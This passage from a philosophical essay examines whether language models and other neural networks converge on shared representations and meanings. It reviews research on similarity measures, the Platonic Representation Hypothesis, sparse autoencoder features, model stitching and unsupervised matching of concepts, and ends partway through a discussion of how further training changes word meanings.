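A and B both place the animals far from the vehicles, but the nearest neighbours within each group differ. The nearest neighbour of "cow" is "sheep" in A and "goat" in B. Their CKA is above 0.99, but their score for mutual nearest neighbours, with k = 1, is 0. Every word has the same nearest neighbour in A and C, so their mutual nearest neighbour score is 1, but C places goats and pigs next to trains and trams, and their CKA is only 0.004.

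CKA therefore depends mostly on large distances and can miss complete disagreement about fine distinctions. The mutual nearest neighbours score doesn't depend on how close the neighbours are, which of them is closest, or where everything else is. Rotating or enlarging a network's whole space changes neither score, as with the correlation of distances.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and texts are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that a network trained on either will come to represent the world that produced both.

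Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places, using mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10. Networks that could solve more of 19 other visual tasks were more similar to one another. They then compared vision networks with language models, giving the vision networks 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Since nobody knew which layers to compare, they compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and took the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision network's neighbours among the images.

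The highest score was only 0.16, however, and Huh and colleagues do not settle whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement. Missing information may explain part of it, because scores rose when they used longer captions. They had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They defend using neighbours instead by saying that exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates may not be critical. A strict holist would disagree, since on that view every relation counts towards meaning.

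They also offer a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose that a network learns which things tend to occur together, and that it does so by giving things a and b vectors whose dot product is, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

This compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. If cows are in 1% of scenes, grass is in 10% and both are in 0.5%, they occur together five times as often as the 0.1% expected by chance, and the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6. Suppose that every scene has exactly one photograph and one caption, and that no two scenes share either. Any two photographs then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on captions will compute the same dot products.

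The argument applies only approximately, because real captions leave things out and some subjects, such as a belief in free speech, are hard to photograph. It is also about which things occur together, and many things that do can't safely be inferred from one another, as one can't infer from the presence of a cow that there is grass.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence in real networks: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They admit that researchers' shared preferences about what to build could also make networks alike.

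### How much similarity arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that these scores partly reflect the size of the networks. One problem is width, the number of dimensions. Suppose that two networks assign completely random vectors to n inputs. If there are many more dimensions than inputs, the vectors within each network are nearly perpendicular to one another. Both tables of dot products then have large numbers where an input meets itself and small numbers everywhere else, so they look alike even though the networks have nothing in common. When both networks have d dimensions, the CKA comes to roughly d/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs that is about 0.33 for 512 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,096. (Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effect on them is smaller.)

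Mutual nearest neighbours hardly has this problem. If the networks are unrelated, each of the first network's k neighbours has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the second network's list, regardless of width. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is 10/1,023, or about 1%. A score of 0.16 means that 1.6 of every ten neighbours match on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

The other problem is that deeper networks tend to get higher scores because they have more pairs of layers to compare. A network of 24 layers and one of 32 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 scores will be above average even if they are all due to chance.

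To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassign the captions to the images and repeat the whole calculation, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They do this many times and set the threshold at the score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. Any score up to the threshold counts as 0, and a higher score s becomes (s − threshold)/(1 − threshold). With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a CKA of 0.85 would become 0.25.

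They applied this to 204 pairs of vision networks and language models, with the same images and captions as before. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with the vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Even the distances between nearby items didn't match after the correction. They therefore replace the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that networks converge only on which things are near each other. They add that such scores have no natural scale, so a lack of evidence for wider convergence doesn't prove there is none.

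### Neighbours, links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on exact numbers. The trend in CKA might have weakened because the networks' overall arrangements differ, or only because the numbers do.

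To find out, they built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they found the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. They then calculated what share of these links two networks have in common. In the table above, each network's tree links each word to the next one along the line. A and C share four of their seven links, and A and B share three.

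All 204 pairs of networks shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the share generally rose with model size, as it did for neighbours. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on global structure too. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour (unless there are ties), and those links make up at least half of the tree. The four links that A and C share are exactly these, although the two networks arrange the words very differently overall. This overlap may partly explain why the two measures had a correlation of 0.968, and it makes the evidence for shared global structure weaker than it seems.

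You et al. next gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. The scores fell to 39% of their former level for neighbours and 35% for links when a 10% difference in length cut the weight to 0.39. With a requirement ten times as strict, both fell below 6%. They acknowledge that a stricter requirement is bound to lower the scores, but the rise in scores with model size also flattened out.

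A theorist who identifies a word's meaning with its exact position among other words should therefore expect even very capable networks to differ in meaning. Someone who wants a coarser mapping from patterns to meanings could propose ignoring distances and keeping only each word's neighbours. That would answer Block's question about which differences to ignore, but it would leave open whether a word's neighbours have much to do with inference.

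### Similar representations and different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models directly with one another. They gave 14 models, and later two larger ones, 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded both the models' activations and their answers.

The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. The average CKA was 0.897 for problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 for problems that at least ten solved. The pattern also held for mutual nearest neighbours and for the larger models. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they proposed this only after seeing the results.

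They also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently. However, a low CKA in late layers is weak evidence of different reasoning, since two models could reach the same conclusions with differently arranged activations.

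The answers are better evidence, because what a model answers to a question is part of its inferential role. The average CKA between two models was 0.951 when they gave different answers and 0.906 when they gave the same answer. So in these tests, greater similarity in activations did not go with greater similarity in role, and if anything it went with less.

Even more surprisingly, pairs of untrained models, with random weights, had a higher average CKA (0.864) than pairs of trained models (0.612). Width may explain some of this, because Usama and Chang did not recalculate their scores as Gröger and colleagues recommend, and some of their models have more than 3,000 dimensions for 800 problems. But width can't explain the mutual nearest neighbour scores, which were 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, when chance would give less than 0.01. A likely explanation is that even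 a random network preserves some information about its input, such as which words two problems share, so problems with similar wording are neighbours in both networks.

Nobody would credit an untrained model with the inference from "Rover is a dog" to "Rover is an animal", so models can get a high similarity score while having hardly any inferential roles worth comparing. To argue from similar activations to similar meanings, a researcher has to show at least that training made the models more similar, but in this study training made them less similar.

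### Whether the same features recur

The measures so far compare inputs. Another approach is to check whether two models contain the same features, such as a direction for mentions of cows. This requires a tool for finding features, usually a sparse autoencoder, and the results depend heavily on that tool.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the activations of a single language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in the other and counted the pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, 30% were shared. Some of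 the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the other autoencoder was a vague one for characters inside longer words.

Each of these comparisons used only one language model, so any differences in the features found could not reflect differences in inferential role. If an autoencoder finds a feature in one model and not in another, then, we can't conclude that the models differ. A match is stronger evidence, because a feature that an unreliable tool finds in both models is probably in both.

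Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, explain part of the instability. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. (Paulo and Belrose used longer lists and a stricter test, both of which lower the figure.) The stable features mattered much more to the model's predictions. The unstable ones were more often about spelling, and 39% of their descriptions mentioned parts of words, compared with 11% for stable ones.

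Gerasimov and colleagues found that although individual unstable features did not recur, together they occupied much the same part of the space in every run. The runs seem to differ like maps of one town drawn with different axes, which can give every place different coordinates. Comparing features one at a time can therefore miss similarities in the space they span, which makes it awkward to identify one concept with one feature.

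*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired each feature in one language model with the feature in another that was active on the same words, then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly. For middle layers of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, the score was 0.70 on a measure that looks for the best linear match between the two spaces, but only about 0.20 on one that correlates distances. Randomly paired features scored below 0.01 on both. As in the comparison of images and captions, the models agreed much better on the looser measure than on distances.

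Lan and colleagues filtered the feature pairs before measuring them, which typically left about 20%. They dropped features for things like punctuation and kept pairs that shared a keyword among the words that activated them most, so the remaining features were the ones most likely to agree. Among smaller groups of features, those for emotions matched well in two pairs of models, but those for countries matched significantly in only one of them. All the models they paired also use the same tokens and have the same basic design. *Towards Universality* (2024) describes a way to look for matching features in Pythia, which is a transformer, and Mamba, which isn't. Such comparisons are needed to find out how much of the agreement comes from the shared design.

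### Connecting one network to another

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers connect the first layers of network A to the last layers of network B with a simple adjustable layer, which can rotate, stretch and shift the vectors. They train only this connecting layer. If the combined network does its task well, A's vectors must contain what B's later layers need, in a form that a simple transformation can convert. In the earlier example of a code rotated by 45 degrees, the connecting layer would only have to rotate it back.

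Huh and colleagues review several successful attempts to connect separately trained networks. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi connected a vision network trained on objects to one trained on places and found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In 2022, Moschella and colleagues showed that some networks can be connected without training the connection if each input is described by its similarities to a fixed set of other inputs. This let the first part of an English model work with the last part of a French one. Merullo and colleagues connected a vision network to a language model through a single linear layer, and the combination could caption images.

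This is closer to inferential role than a comparison of distances, because it depends on what the later layers do with a vector. But success at one task shows only that the information needed for that task survives the transfer. The combined network could label pictures of cows correctly even if network A classified "cows eat meat" as true and network B classified it as false, as long as the task didn't depend on what cows eat. Some of the fit may also come from training the connecting layer, which learns which of A's vectors to match with which of B's. A better test of inferential role would be to connect two language models and ask the combination a wide range of questions, including ones that A and B answer differently. Usama and Chang report that connections between late layers generally fail, which suggests that the parts of a model closest to its answers are the least interchangeable.

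### From similar representations to shared meanings

The experiments with images and captions compare whole pictures and whole sentences, so they don't measure the meaning of any single word. Even for sentences, being neighbours is a poor guide to inference. "The lake is frozen" and "The lake is not frozen" share almost all their words and can easily be neighbours in two models, but only the first lets you safely conclude that you can't row across. Two models could have the same sentences as neighbours even if one handled "not" correctly and the other ignored it.

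Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, examines a general version of the converse question, whether models with the same inferential roles must have similar representations. The paper considers abstract machines that receive inputs, produce outputs and move between hidden states, and proves that machines with identical behaviour can have structures that don't match even approximately. Some do match. For example, a machine with two states can produce 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, a machine with four states can produce the same sequence less efficiently, and the four states can be mapped onto the two. For the smallest possible machines of a certain linear kind, nearly identical behaviour guarantees a nearly identical structure. Cifuentes hopes that this applies to language models, but knows of no experiment that has found such a machine inside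 one.

When models do have similar representations, the cause may be similar training data, since most large language models learn from much the same websites. This is a serious objection to the claim that the models are converging on reality, because models that learn from the same mistakes will also become alike. It matters less to an inferential role theorist, because two models can have the same inferential roles whatever the cause. Two children who grow up in one village may use "broccoli" alike because they heard the same people talk about it, and that is no reason to deny that they mean the same thing. Shared architecture is a more damaging explanation, since the high similarity scores of untrained models suggest that networks can be similar for reasons that have little to do with inference.

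It is also unclear what the representations are supposed to converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different kinds of data have a similar structure but regards the Platonic interpretation as unmotivated. In Huh and colleagues' idealised world, reality is a series of events, and an event isn't a representation, so a representation couldn't turn into one. Huh and colleagues could answer that the networks converge on a representation of how often events occur together, which is a clearer claim but much weaker than the word "Platonic" suggests.

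Landau and Keren argue that finding similar representations in two networks doesn't settle what either network represents. An activation can have several causes, just as both cats and foxes at dusk can cause someone to say "cat", and finding the same pattern of activations in a second network doesn't show what the pattern stands for. They recommend looking at what the later parts of a network use an activation for, and whether that use has succeeded in the past. This fits Shea's view that a system can acquire content through learning, without a history of biological evolution.

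An inferential role theorist can agree that use matters but deny that past success is necessary. For her, an activation helps represent dogs if it leads the model to accept that Rover is an animal, that he probably barks and so on. The fox at dusk is then a problem only for a theory of reference. But this answer makes comparing vectors even less important. To find out whether two models mean the same by "dog", she would do better to ask both of them many questions about dogs and compare the answers. Similar vectors could at most give her some reason to expect agreement on questions she hasn't asked, and Usama and Chang's results show how unreliable that expectation can be.

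One difficulty with comparing answers is that we must decide in advance that the string "dog" in one model corresponds to the string "dog" in the other. CKA and mutual nearest neighbours depend on the same kind of decision because, like the correlation of distances, they need labelled inputs.

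## Matching concepts between systems by their relations alone

Suppose we have the vectors that two language models use for a thousand words, but we don't know which vector stands for which word. We can still measure the distances between vectors within each model. If those distances were enough to match the vectors in one model to those in the other, we could compare the models' meanings without first assuming that they share any. That would answer at least part of the objection that meanings can be similar only if some are identical. In favourable conditions, computer programs can match the vectors surprisingly well.

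### Four concepts without names

The table below gives invented distances between four concepts in one system and between four unnamed concepts, W, X, Y and Z, in another.

| Distance | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | cow–sheep | W–Y |
| 4 | tractor–rain | X–Z |
| 5 | cow–tractor | Y–Z |
| 6 | sheep–tractor | W–Z |
| 7 | cow–rain | X–Y |
| 8 | sheep–rain | W–X |

There are 24 ways to pair the concepts with the letters. "Cow" is the only concept at distance 3 from one concept and 5 from another, and Y is the only letter with those distances to other letters. So "cow" goes with Y, which makes "sheep" W and "tractor" Z, and leaves X for "rain". The remaining distances also match, and none of the other 23 pairings matches every distance.

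Suppose the concepts are the four seasons, and in both systems they lie at the corners of a square, with winter opposite summer. We can match "summer" in one system with any corner of the other system's square. "Winter" must then go with the opposite corner, but "spring" and "autumn" can go with the remaining two corners in either order, so eight pairings fit perfectly.

Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, give the formula that Gromov-Wasserstein matching, a standard method for such problems, tries to make as small as possible:

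Σ (D₁(i, j) − D₂(π(i), π(j)))².

Here D₁ and D₂ are the distances in the two systems, and π(i) is the partner of concept i. For the right pairing in the table, the sum is 0. If we swap the partners of "cow" and "sheep", four distances are wrong by 1 each, so the sum is 4 (counting each pair of concepts once). With 15 concepts there are more than a trillion pairings, so a program can't check them all. It has to start with a guess and improve it, and it can get stuck on a pairing that isn't the best one.

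### Joan's mushrooms and John's

*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) presents a matching program called ABSURDIST as a reply to Fodor. In the paper's example, Joan believes mushrooms grow from spores and John believes they grow from seeds, but their concepts of a mushroom still seem to correspond. The program has to find this correspondence from the distances among Joan's concepts and the distances among John's.

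For each of Joan's concepts q and each of John's concepts x, the program stores a number C(q, x) between 0 and 1, which says how strongly it pairs them. All these numbers start near 0.5. In every round, the program calculates the support for each pair. If both people have n concepts, the support is

Σ e^(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) × C(r, y) / (n − 1),

where r and y run through all the other concepts. In the table above, "cow" is 3 from "sheep" and Y is 3 from W, so the first factor is e⁰, or 1. X is 8 from W, which gives e⁻⁵, or 0.007. Pairing "sheep" with W therefore supports pairing "cow" with Y far more than pairing it with X, and the support grows as the program becomes surer about "sheep" and W. The program also calculates the competition, which is the average strength of the rival pairs that include q or x. C(q, x) rises if 0.4 times the support is greater than 0.6 times the competition,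 and otherwise falls. After 4,000 rounds, any pair above 0.55 counts as a match.

Goldstone and Rogosky tested this kind of matching on random points in a square. They copied the points and shifted each copy slightly, typically by 0.3% of the square's width in each direction. The program matched every point correctly less than half the time with three points, 74% of the time with five and 92% of the time with fifteen. Larger systems are easier to match because each concept has more distances to identify it. Giving the program one correct pair also helped it find others.

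But when the typical shift was 0.6%, the success rate for fifteen points fell to 17%. That is still far better than guessing, but people's concepts surely differ by more than 0.6%. The second system was also a copy of the first, so a correct pairing had to exist.

In 2020, Brett Roads and Bradley Love applied the same idea to systems of concepts drawn from real text, images and sounds. They argued that each concept has a distinctive pattern of similarities to other concepts, that this pattern recurs across systems, and that it could help children learn what words refer to.

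### Translating words without a dictionary

Engineers had a more practical reason to try this. If English and French word vectors had the same arrangement, a computer could translate words without a dictionary. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, started from vectors that networks had learned separately from texts in each language. Their method has three steps:

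1. A mapping moves the vectors of one language into the space of the other, while a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the moved vectors from the real ones. Training adjusts the mapping to fool the discriminator. This is called adversarial training, and it makes the two clouds of vectors roughly overlap.
2. The words that now match best serve as a provisional dictionary, which the program uses to calculate a better mapping.
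3. To translate a word, the program moves its vector and looks for the nearest word in the other language. It corrects for "hubs", words that are close to a great many others.

The calculation in the second step is called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Given pairs of vectors xᵢ and yᵢ, it uses a direct formula to find the rotation or reflection W that minimizes Σ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖². Suppose "cow" is at (1, 0) and "sheep" at (0.8, 0.6), while "vache" is at (0, 1) and "mouton" at (−0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn anticlockwise takes both English words exactly to their French translations. If "goat" is at (0.6, 0.8), the same turn takes it to (−0.8, 0.6), where the nearest French word should be "chèvre".

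Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, do without the discriminator. They alternate between finding the best pairs for the current rotation and the best rotation for the current pairs, and they report significantly better results than with adversarial training. However, a bad first guess can mislead this method, because wrong pairs produce a wrong rotation, which produces more wrong pairs. An earlier method tried hundreds of starting points to avoid this problem.

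Rare words and distant languages are harder to match. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that the more frequent a word is, the better its representations agree across language models. They attribute the weaker agreement on rare words to a lack of data. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) used known translations to fit mappings into English from Korean and one other language. Even with this help, the English word nearest to a new word was seldom its translation, and applying a rotation often made the results worse. The test was hard because the Korean mapping had only 167 word pairs to learn from.

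Many of these methods also use more than relations between words. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, points out that they can exploit how frequent words are and which words the two languages share. That is sensible for translation, but it makes their success weaker evidence that relations alone are enough to match concepts.

### Translating between models

Whole texts are a purer test, because two collections of texts need not share any items. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a single vector, and different models give the same passage very different vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a program called vec2vec that translates one model's vectors into another's. They trained it on a million passages for each model, drawn from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, with no passage in both sets.

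Vec2vec sends vectors from both models into a shared space and out again. Training rewards it for four things:

- Discriminators can't tell translated vectors from real ones, or tell which model a vector in the shared space came from.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model returns almost unchanged.
- So does a vector that goes to the other model and back.
- Translation preserves the dot products between vectors.

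Jha and colleagues tested it by translating a passage's vector and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors in the second model belonged to the same passage. It did for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the models. Some of these scores mean little, because three of the five main models are versions of one older network, BERT, and among those three, untranslated vectors already gave the correct match at least 99% of the time. Between models with different origins, though, untranslated vectors gave almost no correct matches. Gromov-Wasserstein matching did little better, even though it had vectors of the same passages from both models.

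When vec2vec was trained on unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy. It also did much worse on material unlike its training data. On medical records, its accuracy between models with different origins was between 1% and 60%. When one of the models was CLIP, which had learned partly from images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

Dar repeated the main experiment with a much simpler program and only 60,000 sentences. The program sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters and matches the clusters by their similarities to one another. It then describes every sentence by its similarity to each cluster, pairs sentences with similar descriptions, and uses Procrustes alignment to find a rotation. After some refinement, its accuracy was 96% to 100%. It ran in less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec had needed days on a graphics card. For one pair of models,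 accuracy was only about 90% in the bad runs.

This is strong evidence that different models arrange ordinary English texts in similar ways. But the arrangements aren't identical. The average cosine similarity between a translated vector and the right one was only about 0.5 to 0.7 (after subtracting each model's average vector), though that is still enough to pick out one sentence among thousands.

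### Matching images with captions

Matching images to captions is harder. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, match clusters first, as Dar does, and then alternate between choosing pairs and fitting a rotation. They tested this on seven vision networks and three language models, using photographs and captions from separate halves of a collection. On average, 15.4% of captions were closer to a photograph than its true caption was, where chance would give 50%. For CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with their captions, the figure is 0.06%. The method usually maps a photograph to the right region, but the true caption is rarely the closest one.

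In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran this method and several older ones on similar data. They counted a match as a failure if more than 5% of captions were closer than the true one. By that standard, the method of Schnaus and colleagues failed in 68 of 105 cases, Dar's in 102, and vec2vec and the method of Conneau and colleagues in all 105.

Yin and colleagues then pooled the networks. They gave every vision network the same photographs and joined the resulting vectors into one long vector per photograph. They did the same with the captions and language models, then matched the two pooled spaces. The failures disappeared, and on average only 1% of captions were closer than the true one. The method also worked for English and Chinese. With five models for each language and no sentence pairs, it found the right Chinese sentence for 89.5% of English ones, compared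 with 92.9% for a rotation fitted to known translations. Pooling uses labels within each language to identify which vectors from the five models belong to the same sentence, but no labels connect the languages. What several models have in common seems to be easier to match than what any one of them has learned.

### When several pairings fit

Xu and Kanan prove that the problem with the four seasons is general. If we can rearrange a system's concepts without changing any distance between them, then for every pairing, at least one other fits equally well, so a better search can't help. They tested nine evenly spaced hues on a colour circle, which we can rotate or reflect in 18 ways without changing any distance. Starting the program from 320 guesses instead of 5 made almost no difference. People's judgments of the hues' similarity were less regular, and with enough starts the program always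 matched those correctly.

Even an imperfect symmetry can cause mistakes. Xu and Kanan took 93 representations from vision networks, split each one's units in half, and tried to match the colours in one half to those in the other. The correct match paired each colour with itself. The results were badly wrong 75% of the time with the evenly spaced hues, compared with 2% for nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry.

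Most vocabularies are less regular than a colour circle, and a few extra concepts can remove a symmetry. Suppose we add "snow" to the seasons, close to "winter" and equally far from "spring" and "autumn". Six of the eight pairings no longer fit. If we also add "harvest", close to "autumn", only one is left. Relations with a direction also help, and *A graph matching algorithm and its application to conceptual system translation* (Feng, Goldstone and Menkov, 2005) extends ABSURDIST to handle them. If each system records which season comes before which, the order rules out four of the original eight pairings, those that run backwards through the year. Inference has a direction too, so inferential roles should be easier to match than similarities alone.

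The belief that harvests happen in autumn is hardly part of what "autumn" means, and a molecularist would probably leave it out, but here it distinguishes "autumn" from "spring". So the more of a person's beliefs we count, the easier her concepts are to identify, which helps the holist's case. But some beliefs can produce the wrong match. If the only extra concept is "Christmas", which is close to "winter" for a Briton and to "summer" for an Australian, the best pairing will match the Briton's "winter" with the Australian's "summer". We would need more concepts, such as "snow" and "beach", to correct this.

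### Matching the wrong subject

Concepts about different subjects can also have the same structure. The four seasons and the four compass points both lie at the corners of a square, so the seasons in one system match the compass points in another as well as they match its seasons. Such a coincidence is much less likely in a large system, but the distances alone cannot rule it out.

Goldstone and Rogosky quote a 1991 claim by Lenat and Feigenbaum, who were building an enormous database of common knowledge. They claimed that people could rename all its concepts G001, G002 and so on, and still reconstruct the names from their knowledge of the world. That may be true, but they would be matching the database with their own concepts, which already have meanings. Two systems of meaningless symbols could match just as well. Goldstone and Rogosky accept that finding corresponding concepts doesn't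 show what the concepts mean, and their program works best when it combines internal relations with outside evidence, such as a shared label. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, also start from structural similarity, but they require a system to use such correspondences to refer to things and to check its information for consistency.

### A good fit and a correct pairing

Even two unrelated systems have a pairing of concepts that fits best, and it may fit well. With three concepts in each system, we can always match the shortest distance with the shortest and the longest with the longest. The correlation between the two sets of distances is then at least 0.5, unless all the distances in one system are equal. A good fit is therefore evidence that two systems are related only if it is better than the best fit between unrelated systems of the same size. This test is stricter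 than a comparison with random pairings, because choosing the best pairing improves the fit even between unrelated systems. For the same reason, Gröger and colleagues choose the best layers again every time they shuffle their captions.

A better-than-chance fit isn't enough either, because even the best fit can be wrong. Yin and colleagues tried to match medical scans with their captions, and molecules with their descriptions. The resulting pairings were no more accurate than chance, although a rotation fitted to known pairs did much better, especially for molecules. The wrong pairings scored higher than the known-pair rotation on the measure that the program was trying to maximize, so a more thorough search would not have helped.

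In the experiments, researchers find such mistakes by checking labels they had hidden from the program. A holist who wants relations alone to determine which concepts correspond can't use those labels. As a partial substitute, Yin and colleagues check whether a pairing agrees with those obtained from other networks. Given one successful and one failed match between photographs and captions, this test gave the successful one the higher score 97% of the time, compared with 87% for the fit itself. But a pass mark they set on one collection of photographs rejected 13 of 20 successful matches on another.

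### Systems that cover different ground

All these methods work best when the two systems are about the same things. Jha et al. and Dar drew both sets of texts from one collection, so the two sets had different sentences on the same topics. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves for one family of training methods that separately trained networks learn the same representation, up to a rotation. But the proof assumes that the networks' data show the same world, and that the examples they learn to treat as related are related in the same way.

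Matching can still work when two systems cover slightly different concepts. If Joan has a concept of truffles and John has one of morels instead, ABSURDIST can pair the concepts they share and leave those two unpaired. Schnaus and colleagues also got a rough match between photographs from one collection and captions from another. Larger differences are more serious. If one model were trained only on cookbooks and another only on court judgments, a program that must pair every word would still produce a complete dictionary, but most of it would be nonsense. Before trusting the pairing, we would need some reason to think that the models cover the same subjects, and the distances may not provide one.

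### Counterparts

The matching programs refute one version of the circularity charge. Fodor argued that we can't compare two people's concepts without first assuming that they share some beliefs. ABSURDIST and its successors require only that each system have a similarity relation, and that the relation be of the same kind in both. An inferential role theorist can make a parallel assumption about inference, since she can find out which sentences a system accepts given which others without knowing what any of them mean.

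The programs, however, find each concept's counterpart in the other system, which need not have the same meaning. Goldstone and Rogosky think finding counterparts is enough. John's concept of an alligator may be very similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond, because his concept of a crocodile matches hers better. Correspondence is therefore stricter than similarity, yet it allows John and Joan to have different beliefs about crocodiles.

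Matching concepts by their relations works well for communication, where a listener mainly needs to know which of her concepts to use. It doesn't guarantee the identical truth conditions that disagreement requires, since the best English counterpart of "fleuve" is probably "river", which has a broader meaning. Similarly, if we matched the language model's concepts before and after its training on seaweed, "cow" would almost certainly match "cow". A strict holist can accept that and still say that the word's meaning has changed, because a counterpart needs only the most similar position in the network of relations, not an identical one.

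## Whether further training changes what every word means

According to the total change thesis, training a model on the fact about seaweed changes the meaning of every word it uses, including "Moon" and "mortgage". Whether this is true on an inferential role theorist's account depends on how finely she distinguishes inferential roles.

### One training step at three levels of detail

The table gives invented probabilities that a model answers "yes" to five questions, before and after one training step on the sentence about cows and seaweed. Suppose it otherwise answers "no".

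| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Is a cow an animal? | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Does seaweed in a cow's feed reduce its methane? | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Does seaweed in a sheep's feed reduce its methane? | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Does the Moon orbit the Earth? | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| Is a tomato a vegetable? | 0.502 | 0.498 |

If a word's role consists of exact probabilities, as on Field's account, then training a model on one more sentence gives "moon" a new role even if the sentence has nothing to do with astronomy, because the training changes the probabilities for every word.

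If a role consists of the inferences the model accepts, meaning those with a probability above 0.5, only two rows have changed. "Cow" and "seaweed" have new roles, as expected, and "Moon" keeps its old one. But "tomato" also has a new role, because its probability happened to be close to 0.5, while the much larger shift about sheep makes no difference. One could avoid such accidents by requiring at least 0.9 for acceptance and at most 0.1 for rejection, and treating everything in between as undecided, but then this step has changed no roles, not even that of "cow". Further steps on the same sentence might raise 0.58 to 0.95, and "cow" would then get its new role.

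The total change thesis is very nearly true if a word's role is defined by exact probabilities, but false if it is defined by accepted inferences. Nothing in the network favours either definition, but the coarser one fits how we treat people. We don't think a woman has changed what she means by "tomato" because she has become slightly less sure that it is a vegetable. Coarse roles also have an advantage over similarity of meaning, because small differences between checkpoints can add up until the first and last are no longer similar. If no training step changes which inferences are accepted, the last checkpoint accepts exactly the same ones as the first.

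But coarse roles don't keep the meaning of "cow" itself the same once the model learns the new fact, and they don't help a holist who identifies a word's meaning with its position in the whole network.

### Absolute and differential change

The same choice arises for vectors. A word changes absolutely when its coordinates shift, and differentially when its relations to other words shift. Suppose "cow" is at (3, 4) and "sheep" is at (4, 3), so their cosine similarity is 0.96. If training rotates the whole space 90 degrees counterclockwise, "cow" moves to (−4, 3) and "sheep" to (−3, 4), but their similarity is still 0.96. If training instead moves only "sheep", to (5, 0), "cow" changes differentially but not absolutely, because its coordinates stay the same while its similarity to "sheep" drops to 0.6.

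Grindrod and colleagues argue that only differential change could interfere with communication, and they measured it in two small experiments. In the first, they made word vectors from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* by counting which words occur within ten words of each other. The novel has about 522,000 words but a vocabulary of only a few thousand. They then added just under 1,500 words, Ernest Hemingway's story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", and recalculated the vectors. In the second experiment, they used Word2vec, a small neural network that learns word vectors by predicting a missing word from the words around it. They trained one model on 143 million words of Wikipedia and another on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added 21 million words.

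For each of four words, the table shows the three closest words before and after the addition, and how many of the nine or ten closest words stayed on the list.

| Word | Added text | Closest before | Closest after | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| know | Hemingway | understand, it, see | understand, it, see | 9 of 9 |
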